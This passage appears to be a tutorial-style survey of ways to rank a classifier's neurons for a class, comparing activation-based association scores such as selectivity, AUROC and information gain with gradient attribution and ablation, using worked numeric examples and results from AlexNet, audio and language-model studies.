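# Finding the Neurons Associated with a Class: Association Scores and Gradient Attribution Compared

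## What it means for a neuron to belong to a class

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as dog or flamingo. It computes the label from the pixels using thousands of small units called neurons or hidden units. Training adjusts all the units together and nobody assigns units to classes, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones belong to the class "dog".

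Researchers usually score every unit for each class and then rank the units by score. An association score measures how closely a unit's activity follows the class label. An attribution score, often computed from gradients, estimates how much the unit contributes to the network's output for the class. Because the two scores measure different properties, a unit near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of the other.

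### Units, layers, logits and gradients

A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight fixed in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.666. The function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another unit with the same inputs has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

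Units that take the same earlier activations as input form a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, a small filter slides across the picture or the previous layer's output and produces one value for each position. The resulting grid of values is a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid. Many others treat the whole channel as one unit and average its values over all positions, which gives one number per image. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit more broadly as anything that turns an input into a single number, including weighted combinations of neurons.

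The final part of the network is the classifier head. *DD-CAM* (2026) describes vision models as commonly having a feature extractor, which turns the image into a set of internal representations, and a head, which maps those representations to class predictions. The head produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so it labels a photograph a dog if the logits are 8 for dog, 4 for cat, and lower for every other class.

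A gradient describes how fast one quantity changes when another changes by a very small amount. Suppose we raise one unit's activation by 0.01 on a photograph, keep the rest of its layer fixed and recompute the later layers. If the dog logit rises by 0.02, its gradient with respect to that unit is about 2. A negative gradient means that a small increase in activation lowers the logit, and a gradient of zero means that a small change has no effect. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients of one logit with respect to every unit. The same unit may have a different gradient on another image, because some of the later ReLUs will switch on or off.

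### Three questions about one unit

One way to assign a unit to a class is to ask what it responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their unit is active on only the first three. It responds to both dogs but also to the cat, so the label "pet" describes it better than "dog". The literature contains many association scores, which differ in how heavily the response to the cat lowers the unit's score for "dog". All of them are computed from activations and labels alone, so deleting every layer after the unit would not change its score.

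One can also use attribution, which measures how the class output changes with the unit's activity. The result depends heavily on the later layers, because the unit affects the dog logit only through them. It is specific to a class, because more activity in one unit may raise the dog logit and lower the bear logit on the same image. It also has a sign, which activations do not show. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that a highly active unit can inhibit the output. Each gradient is computed for one image, but researchers can average gradients over all the images of a class to get a score for the class.

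Finally, one can ablate the unit, which means fixing its activation at some value, usually zero or the unit's mean, then running the images through the network again and comparing the outputs. Fixing it at the mean removes the unit's variation from image to image but keeps its average level, while zero may be a value that the unit rarely takes in normal operation. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) distinguishes between ablation to find units that matter to a model's overall performance and ablation to find those that matter to one output class. Only the second kind helps determine whether a unit belongs to a class.

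Ablation and gradients can disagree about a unit's effect because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while ablation can make a large one. Suppose a later unit's incoming sum is −0.5, of which an earlier unit contributes −2. The ReLU outputs zero for −0.5 and for nearby values, so the earlier unit's gradient along this path is zero. Ablating the earlier unit to zero raises the sum to 1.5, which switches the later unit on and may change the logits. The gradient correctly gives the slope at the earlier unit's current value, but that slope poorly predicts the effect of such a large change.

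### When a dog unit does nothing for dogs

A unit can be perfectly associated with a class and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose a unit is active on every photograph of a dog and inactive on every other photograph, but all the weights leading from it to the next layer are zero. Any reasonable association score would rate it as a perfect dog unit, yet its gradient is zero on every image, and ablating it does not change any logit.

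*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines part of a network's activations as causally disconnected if one can set it to any value without changing the output. A part is dormant if swapping in the values it takes on other ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but some unusual value would change it substantially. A dormant dog unit would look useless in most ablation experiments, but an experimenter who forced it to an extreme value could conclude that the network depends on it.

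Even when units are connected to the output, the information they carry may not affect the answer. Two units may both respond to grass in the background, one with a weight of +1 on the dog logit and the other with −1. Each has a gradient, and ablating either one shifts the logit, but as long as their activations rise and fall together, the grass has no net effect. The preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) proposes more generally that classifiers retain background information across many channels, and that the later layers combine it with positive and negative signs, so the contributions can reinforce or cancel one another.

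A unit can also matter to a class without being closely associated with it. Feucht and Bau give the example of a snow unit in a scene classifier, which the class "ski resort" depends on. Snow also lies on streets and forests, so the unit's activity follows the ski resort label only loosely, but it can still be one of the units whose removal most impairs recognition of the class. Other units respond to something and then push the output away from it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes such units in language models as depletion neurons. A vision unit of this kind would be strongly associated with dogs but lower the dog logit, so whether it "belongs" to the class depends largely on what one means by the word.

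Antverg and Belinkov (2021) drew the same distinction for language models in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They objected that researchers ranked neurons by the information they encode and neglected whether the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turn this objection into a general rule, drawing on similar disputes in neuroscience. They add that showing a unit matters to the output does not show what it does. A unit whose removal hurts the dog class might detect fur, suppress the wolf class, or merely keep its layer's activations within a normal range.

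Whether the network uses a unit also depends on the output in question. A network can have several heads that each compute something different from the same internal activations, and *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) points out that a concept may be easy to recover from those activations yet play no part in what a given head computes. Similarly, a unit in a classifier can have no effect on the dog logit but be important for the flamingo logit, so an attribution score must be defined for a class as well as a unit.

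### The input side and the output side

Oikarinen and colleagues call a verbal explanation of a unit input-based if it approximates how the network's input determines the unit's activation, and output-based if it approximates how the unit's activation affects the network's output, given the activations of the other units in the layer. Their evaluation methods cover only the input side, but they consider the output side equally important and think an ideal explanation would describe both, possibly in different words.

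The text that activates a neuron may call for a different description from the text it makes a language model produce. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents a feature (the paper's term for a neuron or a direction in activation space) that activates on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. "Business" is a fair description of the inputs and "war" of the outputs, but it takes both to suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes.

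Association scores measure only how a neuron responds to inputs, while ablation tests its effect on the output. Attribution scores are harder to classify because many of them combine a gradient with the activation. Melander and colleagues borrow two terms from neuroscience, calling a unit's sensitivity to the input its receptive field and its effect on the output its projective field. They define the unit's contribution as the product of the two. If contributions are measured from a baseline of zero, a unit that is inactive on dog images contributes nothing to the dog logit on those images, however strongly it is connected to that logit. This is one reason association and attribution rankings overlap.

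### Why units and classes do not pair off

Polysemantic units complicate the search for "the dog neurons" because each one responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs, bicycle wheels and printed text. A unit that responds to both dogs and cats is not polysemantic in this sense, since the single idea of pets covers both. Responding to bicycle wheels weakens a unit's association with dogs, and ablating the unit to affect the recognition of dogs may also damage the recognition of bicycles. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have one correct description in words.

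The first half fails when several units carry the same information, because losing one then changes little. Suppose that, in the earlier photograph with a dog logit of 8 and a cat logit of 4, two identical units each add 3 to the dog logit. Removing one lowers the dog logit to 5 and the classifier still outputs "dog", while removing both lowers it to 2 and changes the output to "cat". An experimenter who ablates units one at a time and counts correct answers would conclude that neither matters, but one who looks at the logits would notice both. Association scores also rate both highly. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) raises this as a weakness of such scores, which can rank a set of units as important although its members duplicate one another.

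The same paper considers the reverse case, in which units are uninformative individually but quite informative together. For example, two units might each be active on half of the dog photographs and half of the others. On dogs they are always both active or both silent, and on everything else exactly one of them is active. Neither unit alone is related to the label, but together they identify every dog. A score computed for one unit at a time will miss them.

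Ablation is also complicated by cases in language models, noted by Hu and colleagues, where later components partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. The measured effect then reflects the reaction of the rest of the network as well as the missing part. They also advise treating the idea that the single neuron is the right unit to study as a hypothesis. The dog class may be spread over a layer so that no short list of units could properly be called the dog neurons.

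### What people do with the rankings

One use is to explain a prediction, such as why the classifier called a particular photograph a dog. Attribution scores for that image indicate which units raised the dog logit, but not what those units respond to, a limitation that the survey of neuron-level methods also noted. An analyst has to learn that by studying inputs, for example by looking at the images that activate each unit most.

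Finding reliance on irrelevant cues requires knowing both what a unit responds to and how the class logit changes with it. A unit that responds to grass is harmless in itself, but if the dog logit rises with it, the classifier may fail on a dog indoors. Melander and colleagues show such a case in groups of channels linked to the class "violin", some of which pick out hands along with shiny wood. However, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cautions that an attribution map, which marks the image regions that count towards a prediction, may keep highlighting a cue at a location that is no longer sufficient to control the prediction.

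A third use is to remove or weaken a class in a model by ablating the units that rank highest for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention model editing and machine unlearning among the applications that better feature descriptions could improve. The ablation succeeds if accuracy on the chosen class (target accuracy) falls while accuracy on all the other classes (off-target accuracy) stays the same. A list based on association alone may include dog units that no later layer uses, and ablating those does not lower accuracy on dogs. If the list includes polysemantic units, such as ones that respond to both dogs and bicycles, ablating them may also lower accuracy on bicycles.

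## Scores computed from activations and labels

Researchers compute an association score by running labelled inputs through the network once, recording every unit's activations, and comparing them with the labels. Which units rank highest can depend on how the score makes that comparison.

### From recordings to an association matrix

The first step is to choose the inputs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, an early convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They kept only the 721,536 it classified correctly. Filtering like this affects the scores, because a network's dog units may not activate on the photographs of dogs that it misclassifies.

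In a convolutional network, the second step is to pool each channel into one number. Averaging over positions weakens responses confined to a small area. If a channel on a 5 × 5 grid has an activation of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.4 and its maximum is 10. The same problem arises in language models because a neuron has one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that averaging over a passage makes a neuron for French nouns indistinguishable from a neuron for French verbs.

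The third step is to compute a score for each class and unit pair and enter it in the association matrix, which has one row per class and one column per unit. Ten classes and 800 units give 8,000 scores. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses a matrix of this shape for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but fills it with attribution scores.

One can then read the matrix by row or by column. The highest scores in the "dog" row give the top units for dogs. The highest score in a unit's column gives the class assigned to that unit. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* labels its 800 units this way, using each unit's mean activation on each of the ten digits. The two readings can conflict. Suppose a unit scores 0.9 for wolves and 0.8 for dogs, and no other unit scores above 0.7 for dogs. It is the top dog unit by row but a wolf unit by column. Also,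 every class has a top ten even if no unit follows it closely, and every unit has a highest-scoring class even if it barely distinguishes between classes.

### Scores based on class means

Let $\mu_c$ be a unit's mean activation on inputs of class $c$, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean activation on the others. The simplest score is the difference of class means:

$$D = \mu_c - \mu_{\text{rest}}$$

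Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a selectivity index modelled on measures from neuroscience. It divides the difference by the sum, with $c$ as the class on which the unit has its highest mean:

$$S = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_c + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on one class only.

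Take a unit with mean activations of 4 on dogs, 1 on cats and 1 on birds. The difference is 4 − 1 = 3 and the index is 3/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If we multiply its activations by ten, the difference rises to 30 and the index stays at 0.6. If we instead add 10 to every activation, the difference stays at 3 and the index falls to 3/25, or 0.12. Ranking by difference therefore places units with large activations higher, while ranking by index does so for units that are close to zero outside their preferred class.

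Neither score depends on how much the activations vary within a class. The correlation between the activation and a class indicator (1 for dogs, 0 for everything else) does:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_{\text{rest}})\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of inputs that belong to the class and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over all inputs. Suppose the three classes are equally common. The example unit's correlation with "dog" is about 0.82 if the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.43 if they have a standard deviation of 3. With the larger spread, many cats activate the unit more than many dogs do. The difference and the index are the same in both cases.

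### Scores based on order and thresholds

Other scores use only the order in which a unit's activations place the inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen dog activates the unit more than a randomly chosen non-dog, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a_{\text{dog}} > a_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_{\text{dog}} = a_{\text{other}})$$

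A unit scores 0.5 if its activation is unrelated to dogs, and 1 if its activation is higher for every dog than for every non-dog. Rescaling the activations or adding a constant to them does not change the score.

Precision among the top activations is the share of a unit's $k$ most active inputs that belong to the class:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{class members among the top } k}{k}$$

Gale and colleagues took this measure from work by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who called a unit an object detector if people saw the same object in more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most. The measure uses only the images that activate a unit most, so a unit can score 1 even if it doesn't activate on most dogs. Recall includes those dogs, since it is the share of all dogs on which the activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Informedness also accounts for false alarms. It is recall minus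 the share of non-dogs on which the activation exceeds the same threshold.

### Scores based on information

Information gain measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. One divides the activations into bins $b$, such as low, medium and high, and computes

$$IG = H(\text{class}) - \sum_b p(b)\,H(\text{class} \mid b)$$

where $p(b)$ is the share of inputs in a bin and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With three equally common classes the initial uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Suppose the example unit is always close to its class means of 4, 1 and 1. A high activation then identifies a dog, and a low one leaves a choice between cat and bird, which is one bit of uncertainty on two thirds of the images. The gain is 0.92 bits.

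A second unit with means of 3, 2 and 1 and equally little variation would identify all three classes. Its gain is the full 1.58 bits, but its selectivity index is only 0.33, so the two scores rank the units in opposite orders. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of the index and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which is another name for the gain. The two scores also diverged in their networks for small images, where batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, lowered the channels' selectivity and raised their mutual information. The gain also depends on the bins. If there are so many bins that each holds a single image, every unit appears perfectly informative.

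One can also measure how evenly a unit's activity spreads over the classes. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, compute the share $P_c$ of each class's inputs on which the unit's activation is above zero, divide by the sum over classes, and take the entropy:

$$E = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}$$

Low entropy means the unit is active mainly on a few classes. A unit that fires on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats and 20% of birds has an entropy of 1.25 bits, against a maximum of 1.58. A unit that fires on 0.8%, 0.2% and 0.2% has the same entropy, although it almost never fires. Channel scores based on TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from document search, are similarly lower for channels that are active for many classes.

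### Rare classes and nearly silent units

The rarity of a class affects some of these scores but not others. Suppose dogs make up one image in a thousand instead of one in three, and the example unit again has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its correlation with "dog" falls from 0.82 to about 0.09, though it responds to dogs exactly as before. This matters little when we compare units within the dog row, since the class is equally rare for all of them. It matters more when we compare classes within a unit's column, because correlations tend to be higher for common classes, so we will tend to assign units to those classes.

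AUROC has the opposite weakness. It does not depend on how rare the class is, so it can make a unit look like a far better detector of a rare class than it is. If a collection holds 10 dogs and 9,990 other images, a unit with an AUROC of 0.99 ranks about 100 of the other images above a dog, on average. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics using two tests of whether a score responds properly to missing or superfluous labels in a unit's proposed explanation. Correlation, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and three other metrics passed. Recall and AUROC failed, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on either alone.

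When classes differ in size, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ also depends on how we average the other classes. Suppose a unit's mean is 4 on its preferred class, 3 on a second class with 10 images and 0 on a third with 90. If we give the two other classes equal weight, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 1.5 and the index is 0.45. If we average over all 100 images, as Gale and colleagues did, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.3 and the index is 0.86.

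For a dead unit, which is zero on every input, the index is zero divided by zero, and Morcos and colleagues assign it a score of 0. Nearly dead units are a bigger problem because they can reach the top of the ranking. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that is active on a single image out of 1,000. Its index is 1, the maximum, because its mean on every other class is zero, while its correlation with the class would be about 0.09. They also constructed the reverse case, a unit with high activations on every class and slightly higher ones on one. The images that activate it most all belong to that class, but its index is 0.06.

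The index also relies on activations never being negative. This is true of ReLU, but GELU, a smoother function used in many language models, can produce negative values. If the two means are 0.2 and −0.1, for example, the index is 3, although its maximum should be 1.

### How far the scores diverged on AlexNet

Gale and colleagues applied several of these scores to the same 233 units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the one after (fc7). Of the fc7 units, 1,487 (about two thirds) had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across the units, the correlation between selectivity index and precision was 0.38, and most other pairs of measures were less closely related.

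The units with the highest values in each hidden layer show that one score can be a poor predictor of the other. Precision here is the share of a unit's 100 most active images that come from a single class.

| Unit | Selected for | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | highest index in fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | highest index in fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| conv5.78 | highest index in conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
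| fc7.255 | highest precision in fc7 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 | highest precision in fc6 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| conv5.0 | highest precision in conv5 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Selecting units by the index alone would favor fc7.31 over fc7.255, even though the images that most activate fc7.31 come from many classes, while those that most activate fc7.255 are nearly all monarch butterflies.

A unit could score high on both measures without being a good detector. Unit fc6.1199 also responds to monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show one. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold set at the top 60 images misses about 95% of them. The unit does not activate at all on 72 of the monarchs. The threshold with the highest informedness detects far more monarchs, but over 99% of the images above it show something else, because fewer than one image in 500 shows a monarch.

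The index was also poor at identifying which class a unit belonged to. In fc7 the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Assigning this unit to a class by column would have been close to arbitrary. Gale and colleagues attribute much of the problem to units that are at zero on most images. For these units, the index depends heavily on how many zeros each class has, while precision depends only on the few strongest activations.

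They concluded that AlexNet had no object detectors in its hidden layers and that measures counting both hits and false alarms describe units better. They admit that the first conclusion depends on how strictly one defines an object detector. A unit for orange and black wings would score badly as a butterfly detector but, like the snow unit for ski resorts, could still be useful for recognising the class. The finding that the measures disagree does not depend on that definition. It comes from an old network, but Gale and colleagues found similar conflicts in a smaller check of units in two later ones, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. In a GoogLeNet trained to recognise objects, the unit that best matched the outlines of buses in one set of annotated images had no buses among its 100 most active images in another set.

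### Firing on the label and on everything else

Several concept-induction studies show how much false alarms matter. Concept induction starts from a unit and searches for a label. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained a convolutional network to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 units of its last hidden layer. For each unit, they used images with at least 80% of its maximum activation as positive examples and images with at most 20% as negative ones. A logic program then searched about two million concepts from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the positive examples and excluded the negative ones.

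To test a label, they searched for it on Google Images and ran the results through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if the unit was active on at least 80% of these images, regardless of how often it was active on images for other labels. The unit labelled "cross walk" was active on 89% of crosswalk images and 29% of images for other labels.

Other labels passed with much less separation. In a follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found that the unit for "building and dome" was active on 90% of images for its label and on 78% of images without it. Because these rates are so close, an active unit is weak evidence that an image shows a domed building. If one image in ten shows one, an active unit raises the probability from 10% to only about 11%.

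These figures count any activation above zero. When the follow-up raised the threshold to 20% of the unit's maximum, the share of non-target images above it fell from 78% to 45%. At 40% of the maximum it was 15%, and at 60% it was under 3%. A higher threshold can also exclude target images, so it trades false alarms for misses. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the maximum also makes the result depend on the single image that produced that maximum.

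Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler propose to give users the non-target percentage as an error margin. For a "buffet" unit at the 20% threshold, it is 12.4%, and they interpret this to mean that at most 12.4% of the unit's detections would be wrong. But the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are, so it can be much higher. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 show a buffet and the unit detects them all. Its activation would also pass the threshold on about 1,225 of the other 9,900 images, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

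The percentages also depend on which images are used. On 1,050 photographs from the scene collection that supplied the training images, the non-target percentage fell from 78% to 26% for "building and dome" but rose from 33% to 40% for "buffet".

Later studies have kept much of this procedure. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms labels with the same 80% rule, followed by a significance test. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) lists a "car" unit that is active on all of its target images and on 66% of the other images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) excludes images that don't activate the unit from the negative examples. Its labels therefore describe what separates strong from weak activation, which may differ from what separates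 activation from no activation.

### Scoring small groups of units

Requiring several units to be active at once reduces false alarms. In the follow-up by Dalal and colleagues, three units had the label "skyscraper", and each was active on between 52% and 70% of images without a skyscraper. All three were active together on 95% of skyscraper images and 29% of the others. Adding a fourth unit cut false alarms to 13% but lowered the share of skyscraper images detected to 81%.

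Sparse probing searches for such groups systematically. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and a $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ units. It gives each chosen unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 4,096 units contains more than 11 billion possible groups of three.

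Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing $k$ units. The fastest ranks units by the absolute difference between their mean activations in the two classes and keeps the top $k$. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until $k$ remain. A third method can find a provably optimal group, but is practical only for small $k$. After each selection, they trained a new probe on the chosen units and measured its F1 score on held-out text. They did this for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

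In one case, they found three neurons that were active on the phrase "social security". All three were polysemantic, and each was sometimes more active on unrelated phrases. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed, because the neurons shared that phrase but not their other triggers.

Some properties can't be detected well from a few neurons. Sparse probes did poorly at telling true from false factual statements, and accuracy rose with the number of neurons until it reached 90% at about 1,024. If a probe works with three neurons but fails with one, each neuron may represent a separate concept. For example, a probe for athletes could combine one neuron per sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together, since only one of the sport neurons should respond to a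 given athlete.

The score also depends on the negative examples. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. Low precision with high recall can suggest that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall can suggest that it responds to something narrower.

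Probes can miss relevant units too. Once a probe includes one of two duplicate units, the second adds nothing, so a search for the smallest group may leave it out. A sparse linear probe would also miss the earlier pair of units that are uninformative alone but identify dogs together, because no weighted sum of their activations separates dogs from the rest. If units were first selected by class means, both would be discarded before the probe was fitted.

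### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Kawamura and colleagues used entropy across classes to study a network trained on sound. The network has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each and learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings, without labels. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on labelled sounds. The test classes came from eight datasets and included animal noises, spoken languages, emotions and musical genres.

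The method first removes the 5% of neurons that are least active, because nearly silent neurons can have misleadingly low entropy. It then keeps the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, depending on the dataset. Finally, it assigns a neuron to a class if the neuron's probability of being active on that class is in the top 5%.

The model trained without labels had class-specific neurons for nearly every class in all eight datasets, averaging 102 per class. The model trained with labels had 55 per class and covered 87% of classes on average. The gap in coverage was widest for speakers grouped by gender and nationality, at 100% against 49%. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that training on fixed labels hinders the formation of neurons specific to new classes.

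The absolute counts partly depend on the selection method, because the second step keeps a fixed percentage of neurons however selective they are. Comparing the two models is more informative because both went through the same filter. Small classes also call for caution, because a neuron may happen not to fire on any clip in a class, which lowers its entropy. The speaker dataset has 1,500 clips from 35 countries, or about 43 per country. A neuron that fired at random on 2% of clips would have about a 42% chance of not firing on any of an average country's 43 clips.

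A "class-specific" neuron can be selected for several classes. In a dataset with 50 classes of everyday sounds, the entropy filter keeps at most about 740 neurons, and an average of 38 are selected per class. That makes about 1,900 assignments, so a typical selected neuron counts for two or three classes. Kawamura and colleagues also compared neurons across datasets. Neurons for women's voices in one speech collection overlapped mainly with those for women's voices in another, but the neurons for coughs overlapped more with those for dogs than with those for coughs in a second dataset. They suspect this is because some coughs sound like barking. The "train" neurons overlapped with the "wind" neurons, probably because recordings of trains often contain wind.

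They also removed some of the shared neurons by setting them to zero. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed little elsewhere, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The notable effect of removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz was higher accuracy on two other genres, country and pop. In the music experiment, the classes that a neuron's activity followed were a poor guide to which classes its removal would affect.

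## Scores computed from gradients

The simplest attribution score is the gradient itself. The others combine it with the unit's activation, a baseline, or gradients from other inputs.

### Attribution to pixels and attribution to units

The word "attribution" also covers methods that score pixels rather than hidden units, such as saliency maps. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, define a saliency map as the absolute value of the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows where in an image a small change would affect the score most.

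"Neuron attribution" has another meaning in the software library Captum. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides the library's methods into primary, layer and neuron attribution. Primary attribution scores the input features, such as pixels. Layer attribution scores the units of a hidden layer, so it is the kind we need to rank units for a class. Neuron attribution mostly explains a unit's own activation. The NeuronGradient function in Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, for example, computes the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to the input. This can show which part of a photograph activates the unit, but not whether the unit affects the dog logit.

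The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" refers to two different methods. Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients attributes a unit's activation to the pixels. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) use the name for a method that attributes the class output to hidden units. Captum's function for that purpose is LayerConductance, which returns one total for each unit in the layer, according to Captum's *Layer Attribution*.

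### The plain gradient

Let $\ell_c$ be the logit of class $c$ and $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ on some input. The plain gradient score is

$$g_{c,i} = \frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial a_i}$$

A channel has one gradient for each position. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) average these gradients to get one score per channel. They wanted to build classifiers for animals the network had never seen, using only descriptions of the animals, and needed to know which channels matter for each class. The scores therefore had to be similar across images of the same class.

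They checked this on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on photographs of 50 animal species. For 10,000 random images, they compared the order in which the gradients ranked the channels. The average rank correlation was 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. They attribute this difference to how ReLU networks work. The network is linear within any region of inputs where the same ReLUs stay on, so the gradients are identical throughout that region, and two images of the same species are more likely to share a region than images of different species.

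Part of the gap may also come from a difference in the logits used. Elsewhere in their method, Selvaraju and colleagues score each image for its own class. If they did so here, a photograph of a horse and one of a whale have gradients from different logits, as well as showing different things. They also report that the gradients depend only weakly on the content of the image, so they could compute them for a new class from any images. This suggests that the plain gradient mainly reflects the weights between the channel and the logit. In a network's last hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the units, so the gradient is the weight, and the correlation within a class would be exactly 1 whatever the images showed.

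The plain gradient therefore ignores how active the unit is. A dead unit can have a large gradient, since the logit would change if the unit became active. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve a ReLU unit's activations and double all its outgoing weights, the network computes the same logits, but the unit's gradient doubles.

### Activation times gradient

Multiplying the gradient by the activation solves both problems. It also gives an estimate of what ablation would do. If we treat the logit as a straight line in $a_i$, with the slope it has at the current activation, then moving the unit from $a_i$ to zero lowers the logit by

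$$\ell_c(a_i) - \ell_c(0) \approx a_i \, g_{c,i}$$

For a unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2, the estimated drop is 6. The estimate is exact if the logit is linear between zero and the current activation, as it is in the last hidden layer. For earlier layers it is a first-order approximation, which ignores any change in the gradient over that range.

For a channel, we have to multiply the activation by the gradient at each position and then add the products. Suppose a channel has two positions, with activations of 4 and 0 and gradients of 1 and −1. The products add up to 4, which is the estimated effect of ablating the channel. If we average the gradients first, we get zero, and the channel appears to have no effect.

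The main advantage of gradient scores over ablation is speed. Ablating 800 units separately means recomputing the output 800 times per image, while a single backward pass gives the estimates for one class across all 800 units.

### Other baselines and attribution patching

Zero is only one possible baseline. For any other value $b_i$, the same reasoning gives

$$\ell_c(a_i) - \ell_c(b_i) \approx (a_i - b_i)\, g_{c,i}$$

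Attribution patching uses this estimate, usually with $b_i$ set to the unit's activation on a second, contrasting input. Activation patching inserts that value and recomputes the output, while attribution patching predicts the result from the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same formula and call it "gradient × difference-from-reference".

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 on a dog photograph, a mean of 2.5 over all images, and a gradient of 2. A second unit has an activation of 0 on the photograph, a mean of 1, and a gradient of −2. With a baseline of zero, the first unit scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the second scores 0. With the mean as the baseline, the first unit scores (3 − 2.5) × 2 = 1, because it is almost as active on the average image, and the second scores (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2, because its usual activity would have lowered the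 dog logit.

### When the local slope is misleading

All of these estimates use the slope at one point, which can be zero for a unit that matters, as in the earlier ReLU example. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with the function

$$f(a) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

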